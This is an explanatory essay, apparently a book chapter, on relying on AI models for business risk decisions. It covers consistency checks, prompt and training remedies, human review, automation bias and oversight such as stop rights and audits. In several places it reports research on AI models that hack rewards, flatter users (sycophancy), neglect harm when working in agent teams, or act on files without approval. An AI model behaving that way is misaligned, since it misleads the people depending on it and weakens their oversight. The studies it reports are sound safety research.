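The strongest evidence in favour of models concerns forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind a team of ten professionals. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the result does not show that either team was better.

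Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

A second comparison, ForecastBench, produced a similar but disputed result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading models had caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were being compared with a fixed past performance. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in protecting their reputation, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where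 the people and the bots competed in the same season.

Few executives forecast as well as these professionals, so a company could reasonably trust a good bot's probabilities over its own managers' on questions about interest rates or elections. Forecasting the success of a bread-machine relaunch is different because much of the relevant information is inside the company, and the managers who run the relaunch affect the result.

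Owners can accept the same forecast, even a perfect one, and still disagree about the decision because they differ in how much risk they can bear. Suppose the competitor still offers $4 million for the bread-machine line, the relaunch would earn $10 million or nothing, and an excellent forecaster puts the chance of success at 45%. Owners who care only about expected value should relaunch, because any chance above 40% is worth more than the offer. Owners who want at least $5 million of expected value before they give up a certain $4 million need a 50% chance, so they should sell. Owners who must repay a $4 million loan next month should sell even if the chance is 80%.

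Forecasting contests score probability estimates, and contestants lose only points when they are wrong, so the contests don't test how well someone decides when a business is at stake. Zheng's investment experiment showed that a model can estimate the chances well and still choose badly. A company that wants to benefit from a model's forecasts should therefore have the owners set the minimum chance of success in advance, ask the model only for the probability, and use ordinary software to compare the two.

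## How consistency checks work and what they miss

The sceptic's fifth premise is that checks and oversight cannot make up for a model's unstable judgement of risk. The simplest safeguard is a consistency check, which gives a model equivalent versions of a decision and compares its answers. A company can run one even when nobody knows the right answer.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

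*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) shows how this works with chess. The program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so no grandmaster can reliably check its judgement of a position. But when a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. If the program's estimate changes after a rotation, at least one of its two estimates is wrong.

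Rotating or reflecting the position changed the estimate by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of 200,000 positions, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A beginner could recognize these mistakes.

The method needs only a relation that the correct answers must satisfy, not the answers themselves. In another test, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, asked whether to grant bail, and then changed the records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the same test can be applied to business decisions. A model that would accept $2 million to settle a lawsuit should also accept $2.1 million on the same terms.

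### A check step by step

Suppose the appliance company wants a model's recommendation on its $6 million claim against the bankrupt retail chain. It could check the model like this:

1. Write the facts as final outcomes, with both probabilities. If the company settles, it keeps $2 million of its goods and loses $4 million. If it goes to court, it has a 1-in-3 chance of keeping all $6 million and a 2-in-3 chance of losing all of it.
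2. Turn those facts into a gain version, a loss version and a neutral version, and make a copy of each with the options in the opposite order.
3. Ask someone who didn't write the versions to confirm that they are equivalent.
4. Run every version many times, each time in a new conversation.
5. Compare the differences between versions with the differences between repeats of the same version.
6. Pass the decision to a person if the difference between versions exceeds a limit set beforehand.

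The third step is easy to underestimate. Zhang and colleagues had two people review all 240 situations in FrameBench, then revised any that failed and had them reviewed again. Even so, their neutral wording gives only the chance of a positive outcome, so it is closer to the gain version than the loss version. Chandramouli and Gernand concede that their two outbreak versions may not match exactly, because one mentions only the people who are saved and the other says that 400 will die.

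Comparing answers to reworded questions with answers to exact repeats keeps the company from blaming the wording for differences caused by randomness. Fluri and colleagues put identical forecasting questions to OpenAI's models several times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large contradictions between paraphrases.

A check that uses only one settlement offer can miss a large inconsistency. Suppose a model would accept any offer above $1.5 million after the gain memo and any above $1.9 million after the loss memo. If the check uses a $2 million offer, the model accepts both times and passes, although its minimum has moved by $400,000. The company should repeat the check with offers from, say, $1 million to $3 million, and compare the amounts at which the model switches from court to settlement.

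### How many runs are enough

Suppose the model settles in 114 of 120 runs with the gain memo and in 104 of 120 with the loss memo. The shares are 95.0% and 86.7%, so the wording gap is 8.3 percentage points. The company would get a slightly different figure if it repeated the test. With shares p₁ and p₂ and n runs per memo, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

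which runs from 1.1 to 15.6 points.

The interval excludes zero, so the wording probably does affect the model. But if the company's limit is 10 points, the model has neither met it nor clearly broken it. More runs would narrow the interval, though only slowly, because halving its width takes four times as many runs. If the two shares stayed the same, the results would be:

| Runs per memo | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
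|---|---|
| 120 | 1.1 to 15.6 points |
| 480 | 4.7 to 11.9 points |
| 1,200 | 6.0 to 10.6 points |
| 2,400 | 6.7 to 9.9 points |

The company would need well over 2,000 runs per memo to confirm that this model is within the limit. A steadier model needs far fewer. If its shares were 95% and 93%, 120 runs per memo would give an interval of about −4 to 8 points, which is inside the limit. The company should decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. The cautious choice is to count it as a failure.

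The simple formula understates the uncertainty when a share is close to 100%. GPT-4.1 with four information cards chose the safe option in all 120 runs under gain wording and in 115 under loss wording. The formula puts the upper end of the interval for the difference at 7.7 points, but the more accurate method Chandramouli and Gernand used puts it at 9.4, barely inside their limit.

The company also learns nothing about a third memo by running the same two another thousand times. Once the interval is reasonably narrow, it is usually better to use the remaining runs to test new wordings.

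*From Model Choice to Model Belief*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that needs fewer queries when a model answers with a single word or letter. It reads the probability that the model gives to each answer, instead of estimating it from many random draws. It works only if the provider reveals those probabilities, and it is less useful for a reasoning model, whose final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write first. The paper also notes that a hosted model's answers can vary for reasons such as how the provider routes requests. A company should therefore test the model through the same service it will use for real decisions.

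### Rewriting the prompt

If a model fails a consistency check, the company can try to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on the conversational FrameBench prompts they had also used to measure run-to-run variation. Frame-robust prompting adds an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt describes the outcome positively or negatively. Probability canonicalization instead states both probabilities in the prompt.

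| Prompt | Recommendations that differed between gain and loss versions | Average rise in the risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Frame-robust prompting | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Probability canonicalization | 6.7% | −0.01 |

Canonicalization reduced the disagreement to about the 7% that Zhang and colleagues had found between repeated runs. It rewrites the gain and loss versions to contain the same sentence about the odds, so only run-to-run variation can make the answers differ. This makes the whole system more consistent, but the model itself remains just as sensitive to wording.

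Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to restate each forecasting question in a standard form and answer that version. The share of questions with large contradictions between paraphrases rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.4%, partly because the model did not always produce the same standard form. A fixed template filled in by ordinary software or an employee avoids this problem.

Instructions alone can make a model's decisions less consistent. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models moral, medical and legal dilemmas, along with conflicts between personal obligations. They reworded each one to stress particular values, a short or long time horizon, or vivid detail. Rewording changed 22% to 32% of the models' decisions, but 51% to 53% when the researchers told the models to judge objectively. Two coin tosses also disagree half the time, so the instruction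 may have made these models answer almost at random.

### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training changes the model so that it gives similar answers to related prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) distinguishes between methods that train the model to produce the same output and methods that train it to have the same internal activity.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, used an output-based method that needs no answer key. They put each question to a model in 4 to 15 wordings, took the majority answer, and trained the model to give that answer under every wording. If no answer had a majority, they skipped the question. Across 11 sets of language tasks, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average, and a standard accuracy score rose by 8.9%. The training also helped with wordings the model had not seen.

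These tasks had right answers, and the majority answer was often the right one. In the settlement case, the majority answer may depend on how many gain-worded and loss-worded memos somebody wrote. If the training set contained ten loss-worded memos and five gain-worded ones, the model could learn to go to court every time. It would then pass the wording check, but only because of an arbitrary choice of training examples.

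Consistency training can also strengthen faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in the scoring of its work, and with two of the methods it did so in 80% of runs. But it usually increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and reduced it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. In one test of sycophancy, a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and a sycophantic model agrees, although the answer is 6.

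Africa and Mani's explanation is that the training tends to suppress behaviour that changes easily and reinforce behaviour that is already stable. This is a serious concern for executive advice because a model that reliably agrees with the manager who is asking may agree even more reliably after training, whether the memo mentions gains or losses.

Hwang and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity while it processed the prompt, rather than retraining it. This reduced the share of changed decisions from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral 7B. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies generally don't have with commercial models.

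### Asking for a probability instead of a choice

A more thorough solution is to use the model only for forecasts and make the choice by a written company rule, so that the attitude to risk no longer comes from the model. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which an explicit function selects the action and the same inputs always lead to the same action.

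Take the toaster that costs $1 million to launch and brings back either $3 million or nothing. A success earns a profit of $2 million, and a failure loses $1 million. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit in millions is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is positive when p is above one third. Owners who care only about expected value can set the threshold there, and more cautious owners can set it higher.

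The same rule can also be used to check the consistency of a model that still makes the choice itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave models equivalent rules stated as a threshold, as the costs of the two possible mistakes, and as a bet. For the toaster, the company could tell the model to launch if the chance of success is above one third, to treat a missed success as twice as bad as a failed launch, or to treat the launch as a bet that wins $2 million or loses $1 million. A model that follows expected value will make the same decision in all three cases.

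Separating the estimate from the choice would have helped in Zheng's experiment, where the pictures changed only the choices, but it helps less when the wording changes the estimate. The models in FrameBench rated an action as riskier under loss wording, so a similar shift might occur when a model has to estimate the odds itself. If the threshold for the bread-machine relaunch is 50%, and the model estimates 55% after one memo and 45% after another, the company's rule will produce opposite decisions.

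The company therefore has to check the estimates too. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a 2026 paper on medical decisions, asks models for a probability and an action separately. Because the way of asking may affect the probability, the paper repeats the estimates with other methods and finds no significant change in the results.

### Contradictions between forecasts

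Forecasts can be checked in more ways than choices can, because probabilities must obey fixed rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten of these rules. One is that the chance an event will happen and the chance it won't must add up to 100%.

The researchers measured a contradiction by the profit somebody could make from it. Suppose a model gives the relaunch a 60% chance of success and, in a new conversation, a 50% chance of failure. If it bet on its own forecasts, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the relaunch succeeds, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it fails. Whoever sold it both tickets would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, making 10 cents either way.

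Another check tests whether a model's probabilities for connected events are consistent. If a model puts the chance of planning permission for the factory site at 50%, and the chance of a sale above $9 million once permission is granted at 60%, it should put the chance of both at 30%. Models that did worse on this check also tended to forecast worse. Across the models tested, the correlation between these contradictions and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Some other checks were much less informative. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

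A company could use these checks to compare models on questions that won't have answers for years. But better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the correlation between the two. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate, nor more consistent on other rules.

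Fluri and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4. When they prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large contradictions between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A company that adjusts its prompts until the model passes one check should therefore reserve some other checks for a final test.

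### What a model can pass and still get wrong

A model that recommends settling every claim at any price has a wording gap of zero. The heavily trained Mistral model that bet nothing even when told to love risk would also look perfectly consistent on such a test. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would satisfy three of their ten rules. It would still fail the rule for connected events, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

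The company should therefore include cases with an obvious answer. If the model accepts $50,000 for the $6 million claim, or refuses $5.9 million, its consistency is no reason to trust it. Accuracy does not guarantee consistency either, so a test should report both. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on questions about law, medicine and finance, and found that a model could be moderately accurate on average and still have almost no consistency across wordings.

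Nobody can list every wording that might affect a model. A gain-and-loss check would miss most of the framings that Hwang and colleagues used. Stressing different values changed between 36% and 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Some of these framings arguably changed the facts too. For example, one described a post containing a harmful ideology as a contested idea that opened a debate. But memos about closing the bread-machine line could differ in the same way, with one stressing profit and another loyalty to the staff.

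Testing a model with random rewording can also make it look safer than it is. Fluri and colleagues tested an older legal model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions. The company should therefore have somebody search for such weak points before a buyer finds them in a negotiation.

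The procedure is hardest to apply to strategy, because it starts with probabilities that managers may not agree on. Suppose the marketing director puts the chance of a successful relaunch at 60% and the finance director puts it at 30%. The company can run the whole check once with each figure. If the model recommends the same thing every time, the managers don't need to settle their argument. If the recommendation changes with the figure, it reflects a real disagreement between the managers, which rewording the question won't resolve.

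A forecast may also affect the result. If the model predicts that the relaunch will fail and managers respond by cutting its advertising, the cut may cause the failure. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle this, because they assume the forecast can't influence the answer.

A model may recognize a test, especially one based on a famous example such as the disease problem, and answer from memory. Its result would then poorly predict how it handles an ordinary memo. The company can reduce this risk by building checks from its own unpublished decisions and making them look like everyday work.

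Whoever writes the standard version also chooses the frame. Zhang and colleagues' standard sentence puts the chance of success before the chance of failure, and they did not report a test with the order reversed. For the settlement, the writer must decide whether to mention the loan covenant, the legal costs or the effect on other retailers. If the form leaves out the covenant, the model can be consistent and still recommend a settlement that ruins the company. A standard form also slants every decision the same way, whereas different managers' memos might be slanted in different directions. The form's designers should have no stake in the decision, and they should try several versions before choosing one.

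### Review by several models

Other models may not catch what the checks miss. The studies of correlated mistakes found that models often share errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate, organizational problem in teams of models to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else.

In one task, models built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the models to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Treating only the 27 sickest patients would already bring the average to $1,445, so the models had to choose between safety and money.

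The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. The same model can therefore strike a different balance between risk and cost when it works in a team, and the size of that change can't be predicted from how the model performs when working alone or from its results on another task. A company that plans to use a team has to run its consistency checks on the whole team.

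In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. Across all five models, single agents caught more of the cases, by 24 percentage points. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, and they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat brought only partial improvement in some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a lead who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. An independent ethics lead also helped when teams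 running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

These experiments used only Anthropic's models and did not test gain and loss wording, but the appliance company could easily create the same problem. Suppose one copy of a model checks the sales forecast for the bread machines, another checks the legal terms, and a third checks the budget. Each may approve its own part without checking whether the company should close the line at all. Making one copy responsible for the whole recommendation, and giving it the owners' limits in writing, should make a review of the complete decision more likely. But that copy runs on the same model as the others, so if loss wording makes all of them gamble, it will probably approve the gamble too.

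## What human approval adds and where it fails

If copies of one model share a weakness, the appliance company can ask a person to approve the result instead. Suppose the model compares three ways of dealing with the bread-machine line, writes a two-page summary and recommends closing the line by March. The chief executive reads the summary and signs. The company can say that a person made the decision, but the chief executive saw only the options and facts in the model's summary.

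The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes this as a general problem in business. A recruiter picks from a shortlist that an AI system drew up, and a procurement director picks from suppliers that it has already ranked. Both have the formal power to choose but little control over how the options were selected and ranked. Another Forum article, *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), adds that a person can test three options rigorously without asking whether those were the right three to consider.

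Both articles are opinion pieces, but experiments have tested parts of their argument. The results give mixed support to the sceptic's claim that oversight can't make up for a model's unstable judgement of risk.

### What a reviewer needs

In the earlier example of the $6 million claim against the bankrupt retail chain, the model reads a memo that describes the options as losses and recommends going to court. A finance director who sees only this recommendation has little reason to object, because settling has the same expected value. To spot the problem, the director would have to know that the memo described losses and that the model recommends settling when the memo describes gains. A company that already runs consistency checks can attach the results to the recommendation.

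The director should also see the options and the original documents before the model's ranking, and needs enough time and knowledge to judge them. None of this helps if refusing is too difficult. According to the World Economic Forum article, oversight becomes ceremonial when managers must defend every departure from a recommendation. If a refusal requires a written justification and an approval takes one click, a busy manager has a good reason to approve.

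A reviewer may also need permission to say "I can't judge this." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. An approval form could include "I can't judge this" as an option and send those cases to someone else.

### How the model's wording reaches the reviewer

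The main weakness of human approval is that the model usually writes the summary the reviewer reads. The wording of a manager's memo can therefore affect the summary and, through it, the reviewer.

There is some evidence that the wording of a question affects how risky a model's answer makes an action sound to people. The people who rated FrameBench answers for Zhang and colleagues scored this on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.24 after gain wording and 3.51 after loss wording. The difference is small, and the raters didn't have to act on the advice.

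A model can also change the tone of a neutral document when summarizing it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared interviews and product reviews with models' summaries of them. Most models changed the framing, for instance from neutral to positive, in about 15% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. The models tested are old, and newer ones may be more faithful.

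In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results on disputed health topics to 2,004 people. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable and those that stressed harms made them less favourable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people intended to do. However, the two kinds of summary gave different information, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. Two summaries of the same facts might have less influence.

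The order in which people read things matters more. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The summary shifted ratings in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and by about 0.4 when they read the reviews first. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second.

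People were also poor judges of the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases. A chief executive who sincerely claims to have decided independently may therefore be wrong.

Closing a product line is much more serious than choosing a dog leash for an imaginary friend, so an executive would presumably read more carefully. But the remedy takes almost no effort. The reviewer can read the original documents and write down a provisional decision before opening the model's summary.

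### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it persists with AI tools but seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

People can defer to wrong AI advice even after forming their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The AI was right in many of the other assessments, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but made the experts' errors larger.

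Some people reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this in both groups it tested, people at the US Military Academy and members of the public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment didn't test whether people notice when the system has left something out, and failing to notice is a bigger danger for an executive reading a summary.

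People seem to resist automation bias better when they are competent and motivated. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no evidence used experts doing realistic work. Executives have a stake in their decisions, but few are experts in something they do once in a career, such as selling a factory.

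A reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of careful checking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting an AI assistant, whose accuracy they varied. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". According to *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), they found that cognitive surrender made people more confident even when the AI was wrong.

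### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems each performed alone and how well they performed together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations so that tests with different scoring can be compared.

| Performance of people and AI together | Average difference |
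|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Compared with people alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Compared with the AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people made the result worse when the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%.

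Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, so a better-argued recommendation may not improve oversight.

This supports the sceptic when the reviewer knows less than the model. A manager who edits a good model's forecast of interest rates will probably make it worse. But the same manager may know that the largest shop the company supplies will drop the whole range if the company stops selling bread machines. If the model lacks that information, the manager should overrule it.

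The experiments date from before July 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. They also measured performance, such as accuracy, while the problem here is inconsistency. A finance director who forecasts no better than the model could still improve its decisions by holding every settlement to the same minimum price.

Another arrangement is to collect both judgements separately, so that neither influences the other, and then combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different kinds of error. The appliance company could do the same with the relaunch. If the marketing director puts the chance of success at 60% and the model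 puts it at 40%, the company can apply the owners' rule to the average, 50%.

### Executives who take advice from AI

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested nearly 300 managers and executives. Everyone saw Nvidia's recent share price and forecast what it would be in a month. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the other half talked with their peers. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and overconfident, and its forecasts got worse. The other group became more cautious, and its forecasts improved.

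The accuracy result is weak because it depends on one share in one month. If Nvidia's price had soared, the optimists might have looked like the better forecasters. The researchers had picked Nvidia because of its large price rise (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The growth in optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since the study, but asking a chatbot a few questions is still not the same as getting a forecast from one of the best Metaculus bots.

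AI advice can also make people's decisions more consistent. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no help, a second could open a chatbot if they wished, a third had to consult it before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

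One question was about sunk costs, money already spent that can't be recovered. People imagined they had booked a hotel room for a meeting and were then offered a better room for free. In another question, a taxi driver takes the route on which fewer drivers arrive late, 11% instead of 15%, but gets stuck behind a truck. Many people switched to the worse route after this bad luck, a mistake a board could easily make after a sensible investment fails. In a third, people saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before estimating how many babies are born in the United States each day.

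| Effect of the irrelevant detail | No AI | Had to consult the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| More people kept the hotel room after paying $300 than after paying $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| More people chose the worse route after a bad journey than after a good one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Difference between median estimates of daily births after the high and low numbers | 24,000 | 2,000 |

The last result is less impressive than it looks because a chatbot can supply the number of births. The taxi result is more relevant to executives.

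The results depended on the chatbot's design. Neither optional access nor the reflective version significantly reduced the sunk-cost effect. On a question about magazine subscriptions, compulsory advice made people more susceptible to a decoy, a poor option that makes an expensive one look like a bargain. The chatbot identified the decoy but still recommended the expensive subscription.

People did no better on similar questions once BIT took the chatbot away, so the advice hadn't taught them to spot the mistakes themselves. Only 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without it, so the people who remained in the compulsory group may have been more patient. Neither BIT nor the Nvidia experiment tested gain and loss wording.

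Executives seem to trust AI more than their staff do. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Among the 503 executives, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of people who manage nobody. This is worrying if the chief executive is supposed to be the last check on a model, but Peck points out that the survey didn't measure whether executives follow AI advice when making important decisions.

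People can trust one adviser more than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ across the three groups.

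### The cost of reviewing everything

One objection to human approval is that it removes the gain from delegation. If a model handles 400 refunds a day and a person spends three minutes checking each one, the checks take 20 hours, which is a day's work for two or three employees, and the company might as well have them handle the refunds themselves.

The reviewers would also stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve so many of an agent's requests that they no longer look closely at each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with computer files, and user review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the agent ran without asking for approval, in some cases because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the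 request showed a command without explaining what it would do.

A rough calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Let e be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, f the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils, L the cost of a wrong decision, and k the cost of the review. Then

value of review = L × (e × c − (1 − e) × f) − k.

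Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but spoils 2% of its good decisions.

| | Small refund | Closing the bread-machine line |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong decision | $30 | $1 million |
| Gain from corrected mistakes | $1.50 | $50,000 |
| Loss from spoiled decisions | $0.54 | $18,000 |
| Cost of the review | $2.00 | $10,000 |
| Value of the review | −$1.04 | +$22,000 |

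The company should review the closure but not each refund. If f, the share of good decisions the reviewer spoils, were above about 5.6%, the company would lose money by reviewing the closure even if the review were free. Owners whose firm couldn't survive a wrong decision may still reasonably pay for a review that loses money on average.

The AI industry is moving in a similar direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants agents to send people only uncertain or high-impact actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also lists other forms of oversight, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions.

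### Matching oversight to the decision

A company has three main ways to oversee a model, and they suit different decisions.

| Form of oversight | Stake | Reversibility | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Large | Low | Rare |
| Spending limits and a later audit | Small, with a cap on the total | Moderate or high | Frequent |
| Right to stop the model | Small at first, but growing | High if somebody acts early | Continuous |

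The sale of the bread-machine line needs the finance director's approval. The competitor still offers $4 million, and the relaunch has an expected value of $5 million. Before opening the model's summary, the director reads the sales records and notes that the owners would give up at most $500,000 of expected value for certainty, so the lowest acceptable price is $4.5 million. The model recommends taking the $4 million. However persuasive the summary is, the director can see that the offer is $500,000 too low, and can refuse the recommendation or ask for other options.

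Spending limits and a monthly audit suit warranty disputes. Suppose a company gets 1,000 disputes a month, and the model may settle or contest any of them as long as no payment exceeds $200 and the monthly total stays below $60,000. Each month, an auditor picks 400 disputes with similar amounts and odds. In half of them, the customer wrote mainly about what they had lost. The model settled 70% of these and 45% of the others. With 200 disputes in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points.

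As with the two settlement claims, nobody approving the disputes one at a time would have noticed this. For frequent decisions, an audit can therefore be cheaper than individual approval and better at finding unstable judgement. The auditor should still rerun some disputes with only the wording changed, because customers who describe their losses may have stronger claims.

A right to stop the model suits continuous work, such as adjusting online advertising every hour. If the model starts to overspend by $2,000 an hour, a manager who notices within an hour can limit the loss to $2,000, but one who notices after 12 hours has lost $24,000, so the company also needs an alarm. Stopping the model can also do harm, for instance if it has cancelled one supplier's contract but hasn't yet signed with the next. And stopping it can't undo a finished action, such as a bad sale of the factory.

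### Treating a model like an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes a way to combine these forms of oversight. He argues that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee, who may make mistakes or come under somebody else's control without being malicious. They should limit what it can access, keep records of its actions that it can't alter, and ensure that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. The controls should be outside the model, and no model should verify its own work.

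Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares this with a bank, which doesn't let an analyst sign for the treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant. The bank keeps an audited register of who may sign for what. The appliance company could keep a similar register of its agents, listing each one's spending limit and the person who can stop it.

Microsoft sells tools for approving agents' actions, so Nadella has a commercial interest in the idea, but it is sensible and much older than language models. It mainly limits the damage a model can do. An employee with authority to spend $50,000 can spend it badly without breaking any rule, and so can a model that takes more or less risk depending on how a memo is worded. The company would still need the auditor's comparison of similar cases to detect that inconsistency.

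The comparison with employees is also flawed because an update can suddenly change a model's attitude to risk. A company often raises a manager's spending limit after a few good years because it expects the manager's judgement to stay the same. With a model, the company should lower the limit after each update until it has tested the new version.

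## Who may hold the authority and who answers for the result

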